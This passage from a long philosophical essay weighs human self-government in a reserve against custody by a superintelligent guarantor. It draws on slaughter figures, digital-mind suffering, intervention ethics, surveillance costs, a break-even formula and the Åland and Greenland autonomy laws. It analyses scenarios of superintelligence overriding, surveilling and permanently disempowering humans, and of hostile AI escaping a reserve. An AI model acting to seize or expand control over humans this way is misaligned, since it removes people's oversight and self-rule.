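Animals are by far the most numerous victims. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) recorded 87.9 billion land animals slaughtered in 2024, most of them chickens (Faunalytics, *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, 2026). That is more than ten for every person alive. The number grew by 1.85% that year, about twice as fast as the human population. The FAO's total leaves out the male chicks that egg producers kill (Our World in Data, 2024).

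The FAO measures fish only by weight. JIRCAS, a Japanese agricultural research centre, reports that the FAO puts the 2024 output of farmed aquatic animals at 103 million tonnes. If the average animal weighed a kilogram, that would be 103 billion animals, and if it weighed 100 grams, about a trillion. The total includes shellfish such as mussels, which may feel nothing.

For every person who dies by violence, humans slaughter about 130,000 land animals. If killing a chicken is more than 1/130,000 as bad as killing a person, then most of the harm from the killing in the table falls on animals. A custodian that could make the same meat without animals could end the slaughter without anyone going hungry. Self-governing humans could use the same technology, but they would have to choose to. A custodian might not end the slaughter, though. If it had learned its values from people, it might keep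 farming animals as they do, and self-government would then add nothing to this harm.

### More territory, more possible victims

Human and animal victims need food and space, but digital minds need little besides power. The number of possible digital victims therefore grows in proportion to the energy in the reserve. The table uses 20 watts per mind, half of Bostrom's figure.

| Reserve | Most minds it could run | Most minds for each of ten billion residents |
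|---|---|---|
| Earth with its sunlight | 9×10^15 | 900,000 |
| The solar system | 2×10^25 | 2×10^15 |
| The Milky Way | 2×10^36 | 2×10^26 |
| 0.01% of the affectable universe | 2×10^41 | 2×10^31 |

These are upper limits, not forecasts. Residents would reach them only by using all the light in the reserve for computing and leaving none for crops or forests. For all those minds to be victims, every resident would also have to be cruel. But even if only one in a billion of the minds the Sun could power were miserable, there would be 2×10^16 miserable minds, or two million for every human resident.

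The last column shows what one person could do with an equal share. A sadist with an equal share of Earth's sunlight could torture 900,000 minds. With an equal share of the Sun's output, they could torture about two billion times as many. If Bostrom is right that resources satisfy human values rather quickly, then as a reserve gets larger, the possible harm grows much faster than the benefit to the people living there.

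Much of the harm might involve no sadism. A comment on *Sanctuary for Humans* mentions violent video games whose opponents are arguably sentient. If a billion players each killed a hundred such opponents a day, 37 trillion would die every year, about 400 times the number of land animals humans now slaughter. The players might do this with a clear conscience because they didn't believe the opponents could feel anything.

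Speed makes it difficult to rescue anyone in time. In one day of torture, a mind running a thousand times as fast as a person would experience almost three years of it. One running a million times as fast, which Shulman and Bostrom think possible, would experience 2,700 years. To prevent this harm, somebody would have to control what the hardware can run before anyone switches it on. Shulman and Bostrom add that engineers might be able to produce misery beyond anything humans can experience.

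### Too small to matter?

*Sanctuary for Humans* dismisses the loss of one solar system because it is a small share of the universe. But if residents filled the solar system with 2×10^25 tortured minds, those minds would be just as small a share, about 10^-20 of the number reachable starlight could support. To be consistent, someone who dismisses the lost resources because their share is small should also dismiss the torture, which few people would be willing to do.

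They might reply that suffering is worse than lost happiness. Suppose every happy mind elsewhere adds one unit of good and every tortured mind in the reserve subtracts k units. If the reserve contains nothing but torture, the proportion of the possible good that the world loses is:

share of the universe × (1 + k)

For the loss to reach even 1% this way, k would have to be 10^18 for the solar system, ten million for the Milky Way and 99 for a reserve of 0.01% of the affectable universe. If torture is a thousand times as bad as a happy life is good, torture throughout the solar system would still be negligible by this measure, but torture throughout the 0.01% reserve would cancel a tenth of the good. Extra weight for suffering therefore can't explain why the harm in a small reserve matters, unless the weight is so great that almost no amount of happiness elsewhere could make up for it.

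People with other moral views can treat the two losses differently. Shulman and Bostrom describe a view on which we have no duty to create happy minds but have strong reasons not to create minds whose lives are worse than nothing. People who hold it should accept large losses to existing humans to prevent such lives. They can consistently say that leaving a star unused is no loss but torturing minds around it is terrible. On a related view, the good in the future only has to outweigh the bad. The starlight within reach could support about 2×10^45 happy minds, so the good could easily outweigh even a solar system full of misery.

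Rights are another reason to reject the argument from small shares. A tortured person has a claim against the torturer, and perhaps against anyone who could easily stop the torture, and that claim doesn't weaken when more people live happily elsewhere. Häggström's comparison with excusing a murder fits torture better than it fits unused resources, because the victims of torture exist, while the minds that unused starlight could have supported do not.

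| View | Unused resources in a solar-system reserve | Torture in the same reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Losses matter by their share of the total | Negligible | Negligible |
| Losses matter by their absolute size | Enormous | Potentially enormous |
| Nobody has to create happy minds, but creating miserable ones is very wrong | No loss, unless existing minds need them | Potentially enormous |
| Good only has to outweigh bad overall | Negligible | Negligible if the rest of the universe goes well |
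| Every victim has a right to protection | A loss only if someone has a claim to them | Every victim counts in full |

The rights view doesn't automatically favour custody, since the residents may also have a right to govern themselves. Some philosophers think letting a harm happen is less bad than causing it, which would give the guarantor a partial excuse. The excuse is weak if the guarantor supplied the torturer's energy, knew the risk and stops others from intervening.

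Shulman and Bostrom think humans could thrive without creating beings whose lives are worse than any human life could be. They therefore want any widely acceptable compromise to include measures against the "ultra-efficient production of disvalue", even if this makes humans somewhat worse off. These measures would limit self-government over one kind of technology but leave humans free to make most other mistakes.

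### When may outsiders step in?

Philosophers asked when one country should interfere in another long before anyone asked a similar question about superintelligence. In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a free country should generally not help another people overthrow its own tyrants. He thought people stay free only if they want freedom enough to face danger for it, and that they learn to value it by fighting for it. If outsiders won it for them, he believed, a general or a group of conspirators would soon take it away.

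Mill made an exception for self-defence. He also thought outsiders could help people resist foreign rule, or a native tyranny that foreign arms kept in power, because the contest no longer tested the people's own strength. They could also demand an end to a long civil war if neither side looked likely to win soon, or if the winner could keep control only through great cruelty.

Mill applied these rules only among nations he considered civilised. He wrote that "barbarians have no rights as a nation" except a right to treatment that would prepare them to become one. A superintelligence might see at least as large a gap between itself and humans as Mill saw between Britain and the peoples it ruled. Anyone who uses his essay to defend human self-government has to reject its exception for "barbarians".

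*The Moral Standing of States* (Walzer, 1980) answers four critics who thought Michael Walzer's theory of war protected tyrants. Walzer argued that foreigners know too little about another country's history and loyalties to judge whether its government suits its people, so they should presume some "fit" between the two unless its absence is obvious. Citizens may judge their government illegitimate and rebel, but foreigners who invade on their behalf override the citizens' judgment about whether and when to take that risk.

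Walzer's main example is Nicaragua. The Sandinista rebels lost a first round of fighting in 1978 and overthrew the Somoza government in 1979. In between, they had to win new allies by making fairly explicit commitments about the regime they would set up. He argues that a foreign rescue in 1978 would have cut this bargaining short and left the foreigners, with whichever rebels they favoured, to decide what government came next.

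Walzer thinks the presumption fails when a government massacres or enslaves its people, or expels very large numbers of them. He also allows outsiders to support a nation that is fighting to leave a larger state, and to balance another foreign power's intervention in a civil war. He does not allow them to invade to end what he calls "ordinary" oppression. David Luban, a critic of Walzer, would permit war in more cases, to defend basic rights to security and subsistence, if the war did not do disproportionate damage.

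Governments later agreed on a threshold closer to Walzer's. According to the United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect*, heads of state accepted in 2005 that every state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They also said they were prepared to act when national authorities "manifestly fail" to do so. The Stanley Center explains that other countries should help by peaceful means and would take any forceful collective action through the Security Council.

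A guarantor that followed a rule like this would not stop most of today's killing. One-sided violence against civilians is the category in the figures above that best matches the four crimes, although some battle deaths also result from war crimes. It accounts for about 12% of the roughly 663,000 deaths from homicide and organised violence. The rule would give no grounds for stopping the slaughter of animals, and it would cover digital minds only if they counted as part of a population.

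Chandran Kukathas would tolerate still more. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he compares society to a group of islands where communities live by their own rules, including some that treat their members in ways most liberals would condemn. The members' main protection is the freedom to leave. On this view, a guarantor could allow harsh communities within the reserve, or even a wholly harsh reserve, as long as it enforced a right of exit.

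A right of exit protects only those who can use it. Small children and chickens can't decide to emigrate. A digital mind can't leave if its owner controls the computer and the network connection. Even if it sent a copy of itself to safety, the owner could still torture the original. The right therefore helps human adults most, and they are also the most likely to have had some say in the reserve's laws.

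### A guarantor that knows the facts

Walzer's argument from ignorance is still persuasive about human outsiders. The UN Statistics Division reports 37,163 documented civilian deaths in armed conflict in 2025, 23% fewer than the year before, but the UN could not establish whether another 13,165 victims were civilians. Uppsala University reports that deaths from one-sided violence rose by more than 400% over the same period, largely because of massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher. The UN and Uppsala figures measure different things, but even a careful reader of both might not know whether 2025 was safer or more dangerous for civilians.

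A guarantor with sensors throughout the reserve would know who had killed whom and could probably predict how people would react if it stepped in, so it would have much less need to presume that a government suits its people. It could also avoid most of the damage that makes wars of rescue so hard to justify. For example, it might free a million digital prisoners by taking over one data centre, whereas an army has to fight its way to a prison camp.

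Mill's fear that freedom won by outsiders wouldn't last is also somewhat weaker here, because a guarantor could protect that freedom for as long as necessary, but people who needed the protection permanently would be close to being in custody. His point about struggle applies even less to the weakest victims, since a mind locked in somebody's computer has no chance to show that it values freedom enough to fight for it.

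Mill's exceptions could even count against a guarantor that stays out. If it keeps every other outsider away from the reserve, it also protects any tyrant there from them. Mill regarded any government that depends on foreign support as a foreign yoke. By that standard, a guarantor that shields a murderous government from rescuers has already sided with that government.

One of Walzer's arguments applies even to an intervention that would succeed without hurting anyone. He imagines an Algeria under a brutal religious dictatorship with deep roots in the country's culture. Sweden has a chemical that, if added to the water, would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats who wouldn't feel they had lost anything. They would then set up a government that respected their rights and treated women as equals. Walzer thinks the Swedes would still be wrong to use it, because the Algerians'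 religion and politics have value for the Algerians.

The chemical resembles the serum in Bostrom's story about the family farm. The objection to using it applies to a superintelligence as much as to Sweden, so a guarantor shouldn't reshape human politics just because it has better ideas. But the objection gives no reason to leave a torturer alone. Walzer wrote that nobody should think of slaves as taking part in self-determination, and he meant slavery in the ordinary dictionary sense. A digital mind that someone owns and torments would seem to be a slave in that sense, if it is a person. The guarantor's knowledge and strength thus weaken the case for tolerating atrocities much more than the case for tolerating bad government.

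A guarantor's greater strength also makes permission to intervene more dangerous. When a country invades another on a humanitarian pretext, the victims can fight back and other governments can object or impose sanctions. Nobody could do much to stop a guarantor that began by rescuing tortured minds and later decided that religious schooling was cruelty to children. Better information wouldn't settle whether the guarantor was right, because people who agree on what happens in a school can still disagree about whether it is abuse.

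### Weapons and hostile AI

Self-government gives residents no authority to endanger people outside the reserve. Even Mill, who was reluctant to interfere in other countries, accepted doing so in self-defence. The residents might build weapons, a hostile AI or self-copying probes, and Earth's sunlight would give them ample energy to launch the probes. They could also blackmail outsiders by threatening to torture copies of them.

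On a scale-sensitive view, even a slight chance of a disaster outside the reserve could outweigh everything in it. If self-government added a one-in-a-billion chance of losing the whole affectable universe, the expected loss would be 2×10^20 times the value of Earth's sunlight.

Most weapons would pose a much smaller risk than that. A hostile AI confined to Earth's sunlight would have less than a billionth of the Sun's power, while the guarantor might have the rest of it and the power of many other stars. The AI would also have to overcome machines that had been preparing for an attack since before it existed. Fighting an attacker with so little power can still take a lot of resources, though, and the estimate has to include them even if the attacker always loses.

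The worst danger would be a weapon that needed very little power. Physicists have speculated about vacuum decay, a change in the state of space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy whatever it reached. Nobody knows whether anyone could trigger it. If residents could trigger it with a small machine, the guarantor's extra stars would not help, and the guarantor would have to stop them before they switched the machine on.

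Constant surveillance would take few resources. If the guarantor assigned every resident a thousand small drones, each with a 20-watt mind, the drones for ten billion people would use 2×10^14 watts. That is 0.1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth and half a trillionth of the Sun's output. The guarantor could also build controls into every computer and robot, so that nobody could run a dangerous program even if the drones missed it. Residents could be rich and do almost anything else they liked.

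The drones would not be enough if the reserve also contained huge numbers of digital minds. Giving each of 9×10^15 minds its own 20-watt watcher would take as much power as running the minds themselves. Inspecting the programs and the hardware would make more sense. If the watchers were conscious, the guarantor would also have to ask whether ten trillion minds ought to spend their lives guarding humans.

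It is harder to be sure that the watching would work forever. A brilliant resident might work out the principles of a new AI without writing anything down and find some unusual material to run it on. Over five billion years, roughly the remaining life of the Sun, even very rare failures become likely. To keep the total chance of failure below one in a billion, the annual chance would have to stay below about 2×10^-19, and nobody can show in advance that a system is that reliable. But people in custody can also think, so custody would carry some of the same risk, and only the additional risk is due to self-government.

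### Self-government under surveillance

If we judge self-government by whose decisions stand, surveillance alone, even with a thousand drones per person, would leave humans in control of law, borders, reproduction and local resources. Controls on computers would take away some of their authority over technology. They would lose less if the controls blocked only a few kinds of program than if all new software needed the guarantor's approval.

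But the test may miss much of what surveillance would do. A secret ballot protects voters from anyone who might punish or reward them, and drones in the polling booth would make it hard to keep votes secret. A parliament that wanted to renegotiate the guarantee would have to plan its strategy while the guarantor watched. People might also stop criticising the guarantor out of fear, even if it never punished anyone. The guarantor would then never need to overrule them, and they would count as self-governing under the test.

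Surveillance would also weaken the argument for not intervening in human cruelty. A guarantor that watches every room for weapons would see beatings and tortured minds too, so if it did nothing, that would be a deliberate choice. Residents might reasonably fear that a system built to find weapons would gradually take over police work.

Watching only the border would be much less intrusive, because people on Earth would keep their privacy. Sensors spread over a sphere with a radius of 1.5 million kilometres around Earth could detect a probe or a missile on its way out. The sphere has an area of about 2.8×10^13 square kilometres, so one 20-watt sensor for every thousand square kilometres would use 6×10^11 watts, about 1/300,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

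Monitoring only the border would not detect the torture of a child or a digital mind, and it would be useless against vacuum decay. Whether it is enough depends on what residents could build in secret. The guarantor has no need to monitor people's homes if every serious danger has to cross the border slowly enough for someone to stop it. But if a machine in a basement could destroy other galaxies, outsiders would have strong reason to insist on monitoring homes too, and residents would have to govern themselves while a far more powerful party watched them.

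## Count what self-government gives back

People may prefer their own laws to custody even if they have to live with crime, war and a guarantor's sensors, and outsiders may have something to gain from leaving them alone. These gains reduce the cost:

net extra cost = extra costs of self-government − extra gains from self-government

As with the costs, only the difference from custody counts. Custody also provides good health, long life and plenty to eat, so these are not gains from self-government.

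Gains to humans should be counted separately from gains to everyone, because moral views weigh them differently. If governing themselves makes ten billion lives better, that matters a great deal to someone who cares mainly about existing people. On a scale-sensitive view, that benefit is tiny compared with the value of the 2×10^45 minds that reachable starlight could support. Someone with that view will want to know whether human self-government improves what happens in the rest of the universe.

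### Why good treatment might not be enough

People often defend self-government by its results. Citizens know their own needs better than distant rulers do, and rulers they can't remove tend to neglect or rob them. Neither reason works well against rule by a kind superintelligence, which might understand people's needs better than they do and would have no use for their property. Anyone arguing against such rule therefore has to show that self-government matters even when the rulers treat everyone well.

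The usual test case is a colonial power that runs honest courts and good schools and takes nothing for itself. Many people think its subjects would still have a complaint, because they had no part in making the institutions they live under and can't regard them as their own. On this view, people have an interest in shaping their institutions as well as in what those institutions provide. A custodian could hear petitions and weigh everyone's interests, as a benevolent king might, but the people under it would still have no power over its decisions.

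The argument is strongest for people who value taking part in politics. It may also support having many governments instead of one. The political philosopher David Miller describes self-determination as a people's ability to choose its own laws and policies "free from outside domination". He asks what makes a group of individuals a people with this right, and he thinks theories inspired by Kant, including those of Anna Stilz and Jeremy Waldron, can't give a plausible answer without quietly relying on the political identities they are meant to avoid. If shared identity matters, a world parliament could seem as foreign to a small nation as a custodian would, and promising self-government to humanity as a whole would give that nation little.

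Defenders of custody can reply that almost nobody's vote changes anything in a population of ten billion, and that everyone on the losing side lives under laws they opposed. Most people can run their own lives if they have personal freedom, such as the freedom to choose their work, partner and religion, and a good custodian could protect those freedoms better than many elected governments do. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov expects that a superintelligence that kept humanity around would also know not to over-optimise people's lives or solve so many problems that they had no meaningful challenges left. People in its care could still build businesses, raise families and argue about art, and would lose only a tiny share in decisions that the custodian would make better.

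A custodian and a guarantor of self-government could both change their minds, so that risk alone isn't much of a reason to prefer self-government. But humans would notice a broken promise of self-government as soon as the guarantor blocked one of their laws, whereas a custodian could get gradually worse without any clear sign. Humans would also still have courts, parliaments and the habit of deciding things together, although these would be little use against a superintelligence.

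We can calculate how much sharing in decisions would have to improve people's lives to make up for deaths from violence, but not whether it improves them at all. At current rates, homicide and organised violence would kill about 808,000 people a year in a population of ten billion. If each victim loses 40 years, the total loss is 32 million years of life, or 0.3% of the ten billion years that the population lives through in one year. Self-government would make up for those deaths if it improved everyone's life by 0.3%. If better medicine meant that each victim would otherwise have lived another 1,000 years, the improvement would have to be 8%.

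These figures leave out animals and digital minds, and they are based on the assumption that a custodian would prevent every killing. Small benefits to billions of people can also outweigh the deaths of a few in this calculation. Anyone who thinks victims have a right to protection may reject that tradeoff.

### American Indian nations

Nobody has lived under a superintelligent custodian, but governments have often ruled peoples they claimed to be looking after. In the United States, the Bureau of Indian Affairs carried out federal policy on American Indian reservations and for decades closely supervised many tribal governments. Since the 1970s, federal policy has promoted tribal self-government. Kalt and Cornell, in *American Indian Self-Determination*, call this the only policy to have made significant progress against poor social, cultural and economic conditions in Native communities.

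Cornell and Kalt (2005), in *Two Approaches to Economic Development on American Indian Reservations*, describe how the older approach went wrong. Officials set aside most federal money for specific purposes, with little attention to differences between tribes. In the 1980s, for example, the Economic Development Administration offered money for motels and industrial parks. Many tribes badly needed jobs and took the money without asking whether the projects made sense locally. Some projects succeeded, but a decade later reservations had more than their share of boarded-up motels and empty industrial parks.

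The approach also damaged tribal politics. The federal government sent resources through tribal governments but denied them the power to change their nations' course. Elected leaders spent much of their time handing out jobs, money and favours, and factions fought over who would distribute them. A custodian that supplied everything and let human councils distribute it might produce the same kind of politics.

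Cornell and Kalt contrast this with tribes that took control and strengthened their institutions. In the mid-1960s, the White Mountain Apache Tribe in Arizona told federal officials to attend council meetings only when invited. It also put armed men on a road to stop the BIA from renewing leases on lakeside homesites, which outsiders were getting for a fraction of the market price. The BIA backed down, and two decades of economic growth followed. The Confederated Salish and Kootenai Tribes in Montana reformed their government in the 1980s and gradually took over many tasks from federal agencies. The Mississippi Choctaw nearly eliminated unemployment on their lands and had to hire thousands of non-Indians.

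These conclusions rest on more than 15 years of research, much of it on tribes that had done strikingly well. Studying successes can show how they happened without showing how often self-government fails. Cornell and Kalt acknowledge that they are generalising from varied cases. They report that success doesn't seem to depend directly on a nation's assets or its distance from markets, except for casinos, whose biggest successes have depended heavily on nearby customers.

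*Where Does Economic Development Really Come From* (Cornell and Kalt, 1995) makes a more controlled comparison between Apache and Sioux reservations, whose constitutions followed a common form that the federal government had imposed. The Apache economies were relatively successful, while the Sioux ones were poor. Cornell and Kalt attribute the difference to older ideas about what makes political power legitimate, which among the Apache happened to match the structure of the imposed constitution. The similar formal rules can't explain the gap, but other differences between the two peoples might.

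This finding supports self-government less than it first seems to. Outsiders wrote the Apache constitution too, and it worked because it happened to fit Apache political ideas. A superintelligent custodian that understood a people's political ideas could write them a fitting constitution on purpose. The study therefore supports institutions that people accept as legitimate, whoever writes them. Self-government would still have an advantage if people accept rules more readily when they have made them, but the comparison doesn't test that.

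The BIA was also a poor custodian. Self-government can easily do better than an agency that leases out a tribe's lakeshore too cheaply, so these cases are weak evidence of how self-rule would compare with a kind and competent custodian. Most of the measured gains are in jobs and income, which a superintelligence could provide directly. The evidence matters more if the likely alternative to self-government is careless or self-interested custody.

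### An Earth for humans and a cosmos for something better

The gains to everyone depend on what a reserve would do for the rest of the universe. Baum and Owe give three main reasons for their Earth-Cosmos Binary, which would keep one part of the cosmos for earthly life and "radically optimise" the rest. Radically optimising means rearranging matter to achieve as much as possible of some chosen good, for instance by turning a planet into a giant mind that experiences well-being.

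Baum and Owe begin with a moral compromise. Humans didn't evolve to produce as much moral value as possible, so something else could probably produce more, and they think it is wrong to favour a species just because it is one's own. But they take seriously the intuitions that human extinction would be a terrible loss, that asking people to bring about the deaths of everyone they love demands too much, and that there is value in preserving things roughly as they are. Their compromise is to divide the cosmos, which would give each side most of what it wants. Life from Earth would keep Earth's vicinity but not spread beyond it, and the rest would be optimised for moral value.

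The division could also prevent a war. People might fight over whether to build machines that could replace them, or over whose values those machines should serve. Guaranteeing Earth to humans would give opponents of the machines less to fear. Baum and Owe suggest that different groups could each optimise a part of the remaining cosmos, so it wouldn't have to follow a single set of values. They add that a compromise is fairer because nobody taking part has to accept something they object to, but they admit that most of those affected, including future beings, couldn't take part.

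Their third reason is that Earth would be a hedge against error. If people told an AI to maximise happiness and it filled the cosmos with worthless smiley faces, Earth would still be there. Earth would also protect something of value if the people who chose the goal had made a moral mistake. The hedge works only if the mistake stays outside the boundary, and Baum and Owe acknowledge that a failure could destroy Earth too.

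Baum and Owe consider the objection that the plan preserves too much. If turning a desert into a forest is an improvement, it may be better to optimise Earth as well, and they say they can't definitively reject this. Others object that the plan preserves too little, because they think natural processes have value even on lifeless planets and want to leave the whole cosmos alone. Baum and Owe reply that a living Earth is clearly worth more than a dead planet, so turning dead planets into something like Earth would be good.

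A third objection is that humans and optimised beings might do better living together. The beings could help solve human problems, and they might enjoy having humans around as pets or historical specimens. Baum and Owe suspect that such beings would enjoy an intact Earth more, "as something akin to a wildlife preserve". The last objection is that if the future could contain infinite value, adding or losing a finite amount doesn't change the total, so it is hard to say that any plan is better than another. Baum and Owe leave this problem open, along with the question of whether to postpone the whole decision.

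Baum and Owe find the overall case strong but not conclusive. The journal *Futures* published a version by Baum alone in April 2026. Baum calls that version "a rough proposal" in *Publications*, the list of papers on his website.

### Does preserving humans mean letting them govern?

Baum and Owe defend preserving humans, but custody could do that without letting them govern themselves, just as a wildlife preserve protects animals that have no say in its rules.

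The moral compromise gives self-government some support. If the aim is to keep human life more or less as it is, that includes elections, parliaments and disputes over taxes. Replacing them with a custodian would be one of the largest changes in history. But preservation could also restrict self-government. Baum and Owe say that preserving something means keeping changes within some range. A free people might vote to upload themselves or build over the last forests, and a guarantor committed to preservation would then have a reason to overrule them.

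Baum and Owe's argument from political compromise supports self-government more strongly, because people bargain for what they want. Someone who objects to advanced AI because it would rule over humans gets nothing from a promise to rule them kindly. If enough people feel this way, only self-government would prevent conflict. Shulman and Bostrom likewise list game theory and realpolitik among their reasons for giving humans 0.01% of resources. Preventing conflict is a gain only while humans can still obstruct or fight. After the bargain, a much stronger guarantor would need some other reason to keep its side.

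Self-government could also make the hedge more reliable. If the same AI optimises the cosmos and manages Earth, one mistake in its values could ruin both. Humans who make their own decisions could preserve different values and might notice if something went wrong elsewhere. But they couldn't do much about it, and an AI that filled the cosmos with smiley faces might not leave Earth alone. A separate custodian with different values could provide a similar hedge without human rule.

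Baum and Owe compare all humans to Indigenous peoples because humans have deep roots on Earth, and they want to avoid repeating the mistreatment that many Indigenous peoples have suffered. They propose preserves like national parks to protect places where other life has deep roots. But an Indigenous nation that demands authority over its land is asking for more than a preserve. If the comparison is a good one, it points towards self-government for humans, a question the rest of their argument leaves open.

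### Thinking without a gun to the head

*Sanctuary for Humans* adds a different gain, one that goes to everyone. It assumes that AI safety succeeds and humans decide the future of the universe. They might fill it with people much like themselves or with stranger beings, such as digital minds. If digital people matter as much as biological ones and need far fewer resources, and if more good lives make the universe better, a future with digital people could be thousands or millions of times better than one with only people like us.

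People may be unable to judge fairly whether humans ought to survive while their own survival depends on the answer, because they have a strong motive to adopt values that imply they should. They may also distrust the discussion, because those in charge could be eager to get rid of humans for no good reason. On this argument, promising everyone now alive a permanent sanctuary would remove that threat and let them think more clearly about everything else. A small improvement in how people use the rest of the universe could be worth far more than the one star system set aside for the sanctuary.

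The argument is plausible, since people tend to reason badly about conclusions that threaten them. But feeling safe might also make them careless about a universe they would never have to live in, and it wouldn't give them knowledge or judgment. One commenter doubts that most people could decide sensibly even about a share of their own, and gives the example of someone who believes stars are fake.

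The argument so far supports a survival guarantee more than self-government. If people fear only death, trustworthy custody is enough to calm them. Self-government reassures them more if they also fear losing control, as many probably do. Someone who expects a future of digital minds to put humans in permanent care might reject that future for that alone, however good it would be for the digital minds. The gain also depends on humans having some influence over the outcome. If the guarantor has already decided what to do with the universe, clearer human thinking won't improve that decision.

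### The break-even rule

To see how much a reserve would have to improve the rest of the universe, suppose the future outside it is either good or worthless. Let p be the chance of a good outcome without a reserve, s the share of resources the reserve takes, and d the amount by which the reserve raises that chance. A good outcome that uses all resources has a value of 1.

Without the reserve, the expected value is p. With it, the chance of a good outcome rises to p + d, but only 1 − s of the resources are left for that outcome. The reserve pays for itself if

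(p + d)(1 − s) ≥ p

which means

d ≥ p × s/(1 − s)

If p is 0.5 and s is 0.0001, then d has to be at least 0.00005, or 0.005 percentage points.

| Reserve | Share of reachable starlight | Smallest rise that pays if p = 0.5 | One chance in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solar system | 10^-20 | 5×10^-21 | 200 billion billion |
| The Milky Way | 10^-9 | 5×10^-10 | 2 billion |
| 0.01% of the affectable universe | 10^-4 | 5×10^-5 | 20,000 |

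The rule compares a reserve with no reserve. To compare self-government with custody, let p be the chance of a good outcome under custody and c the share that custody would use. The condition becomes

d ≥ p × (s − c)/(1 − s)

If both arrangements use the same reserve, s equals c and the threshold is zero. Any increase in the chance of a good outcome then favours self-government, and any decrease favours custody. Gains that custody would also bring, such as freedom from the fear of extinction, are already included in p, so they don't count again.

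The thresholds are so low that almost any benefit seems large enough, but an equally small harm is just as easy to imagine. Self-governing humans might peacefully settle a dispute that would otherwise have led to war, or they might vote to stop all space travel. Nobody could measure a change of 0.005 percentage points in the chance of a good universe, or even be sure whether it was a rise or a fall. So for a small reserve, the argument is about whether self-government raises or lowers that chance, and the size of the reserve hardly matters.

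The simple rule also ignores delay, which would add about 1.5×10^-10 to s for each year of waiting.

It also counts everything inside the reserve as worthless. If the reserve instead reliably produces r times as much value from its resources as the best possible use would, the required rise falls to s × (p − r)/(1 − s). If humans are a thousandth as efficient as super-beneficiaries, r is 0.001, which makes almost no difference when p is 0.5. But if the rest of the universe has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of going well, the reserve is worth having even if it doesn't raise that chance. This quantifies Baum and Owe's hedge, which works only if the reserve survives whatever goes wrong outside.

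Some bad outcomes would have negative value. If failure would be as bad as success would be good, and the two were equally likely, the expected value of the rest of the universe would be zero, so withholding part of it would lose nothing on average.

If the chance of success is already above 1 − s, even certainty wouldn't make up for the share lost to a reserve. The rule also applies only to people who think twice the resources bring twice the value. It doesn't account for the belief that humans have a right to govern themselves, or that victims inside the reserve have a right to be rescued.

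### A small reserve as a great loss

Nesov accepts that people in a small reserve could live very well, but objects that they could never become much more than they are. A given amount of matter can do only so much computing, and only so much matter fits around one star. Spreading a mind over several stars makes it slow, because signals take years to travel between them. Individuals with a tiny share could therefore never grow to match the strongest superintelligences.

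The limit would tighten in the distant future. After the stars burn out, everyone will have to live on whatever they have stored, and eventually protons may decay and black holes evaporate. A civilisation with small reserves would have to shrink or stop sooner. In a comment on his essay, Nesov gives rough chances of 20% for extinction, 2% for humanity getting a significant part of the universe, and perhaps 1% for a future that distorts what humans would have wanted. That leaves about 77% for the comfortable but permanent disempowerment he describes.

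Nesov would rather postpone the creation of rivals, even for 1,000 years. Humanity would lose about 1.5×10^-7 of the reachable universe by waiting that long, whereas a 0.01% reserve would leave it without 99.99%. He thinks humanity itself would create nearly all the other threats to its existence during that time, and that if it could enforce such a pause, it could probably deal with them too. That seems optimistic, because controlling AI wouldn't guarantee control of engineered diseases or nuclear weapons. Many people alive now would also die waiting for medicine that AI might have provided.

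How bad the loss is depends on what people would do with more resources. The loss is small if Bostrom is right about how quickly resources satisfy people. But Nesov has in mind descendants who keep growing. He counts any minds that develop from human civilisation, and that it would endorse, as humanity's future, even if none of them were ever human. One of his readers asks why intelligent beings should always want more, when many wisdom traditions recommend moderation. Another replies that the greedy would outcompete the moderate. That reply is weaker inside a reserve, because a guarantor that keeps its promise would protect moderate people from greedier outsiders.

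If the reserve is the same size, the limit on growth is the same under custody and self-government, so it isn't a cost of self-government. But under self-government, humans choose how to live within that limit, instead of a custodian choosing for them. They could put all their matter into a few enormous minds, divide it among billions of ordinary lives, or save most of it for after the stars burn out.

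Giving humans enough to satisfy Nesov would greatly raise the break-even threshold. If p is 0.5, reserving a tenth of everything for humans has to raise the chance of a good outcome elsewhere by 5.6 percentage points. Reserving half has to raise it by 50 points, to certainty. These thresholds assume that the humans' share is wasted. But if their descendants grew into beings that used resources as well as anyone else could, and were at least as likely to succeed as the rest of the universe, reserving even half of everything would lose no value on a scale-sensitive view.

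## Choose terms that lower the cost

Few people drafting a promise of self-government would ask for half the universe, and the cost of a smaller reserve depends heavily on the wording. Two drafts could both give humans the solar system, but if one also let them stop ships from leaving, that draft could cost nearly everything else within reach.

### Åland and Greenland

Some agreements already combine self-rule with outside limits. One example is Åland, a group of Swedish-speaking islands in Finland. According to the introduction to the *Act on the Autonomy of Åland* (1991), in a translation published by Finland's legal database, Finlex, the islanders hoped to rejoin Sweden after Finland became independent, and at first they refused the autonomy law that Finland's parliament passed for them in 1920. The League of Nations gave Finland sovereignty over the islands in 1921, and Finland agreed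 to protect the islanders' language, culture and customs.

Greenland has 57,000 people and belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark. Its powers come from the *Act on Greenland Self-Government* (Statsministeriet, the Danish Prime Minister's Office, 2009). The table sorts the powers in both laws by the same five matters that separate custody from self-government, plus defence.

| Matter | Åland | Greenland |
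|---|---|---|
| Law | Decides on schools, health care and public order. Finland keeps most criminal law, the courts and freedom of speech | Decides on most daily matters and may take over police, courts and criminal law. Denmark keeps the constitution and the Supreme Court |
| Borders | Decides who may vote in its elections. Finland keeps citizenship and immigration | May take over border control. Denmark keeps nationality |
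| Reproduction | Finland keeps family law, abortion and artificial insemination | May take over family law |
| Technology | Can refuse a nuclear power plant. Finland keeps aviation and most of telecommunications | May take over aviation and radio communications |
| Local resources | Decides on farming, fishing and mining rights. Finland keeps most taxes | Runs its public finances and, since 2010, its minerals |
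| Defence and foreign policy | Finland | Denmark |

Neither territory governs itself completely. The Åland law lists 27 areas for the islands and 42 for Finland, though at least one of Finland's, the stamping of precious metals, is minor. The Danish Prime Minister's Office writes in *Greenland* that the Danish constitution does not allow Denmark to transfer the powers it keeps, which also include monetary policy.

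Ålanders vote in Finnish elections and Greenlanders elect two members of the Danish parliament, which gives both peoples some influence over the stronger party. Humans in a reserve might have no vote in the guarantor's decisions and no court that could overrule it, so terms that work for Åland could be too weak for them.

### A fixed place or a percentage

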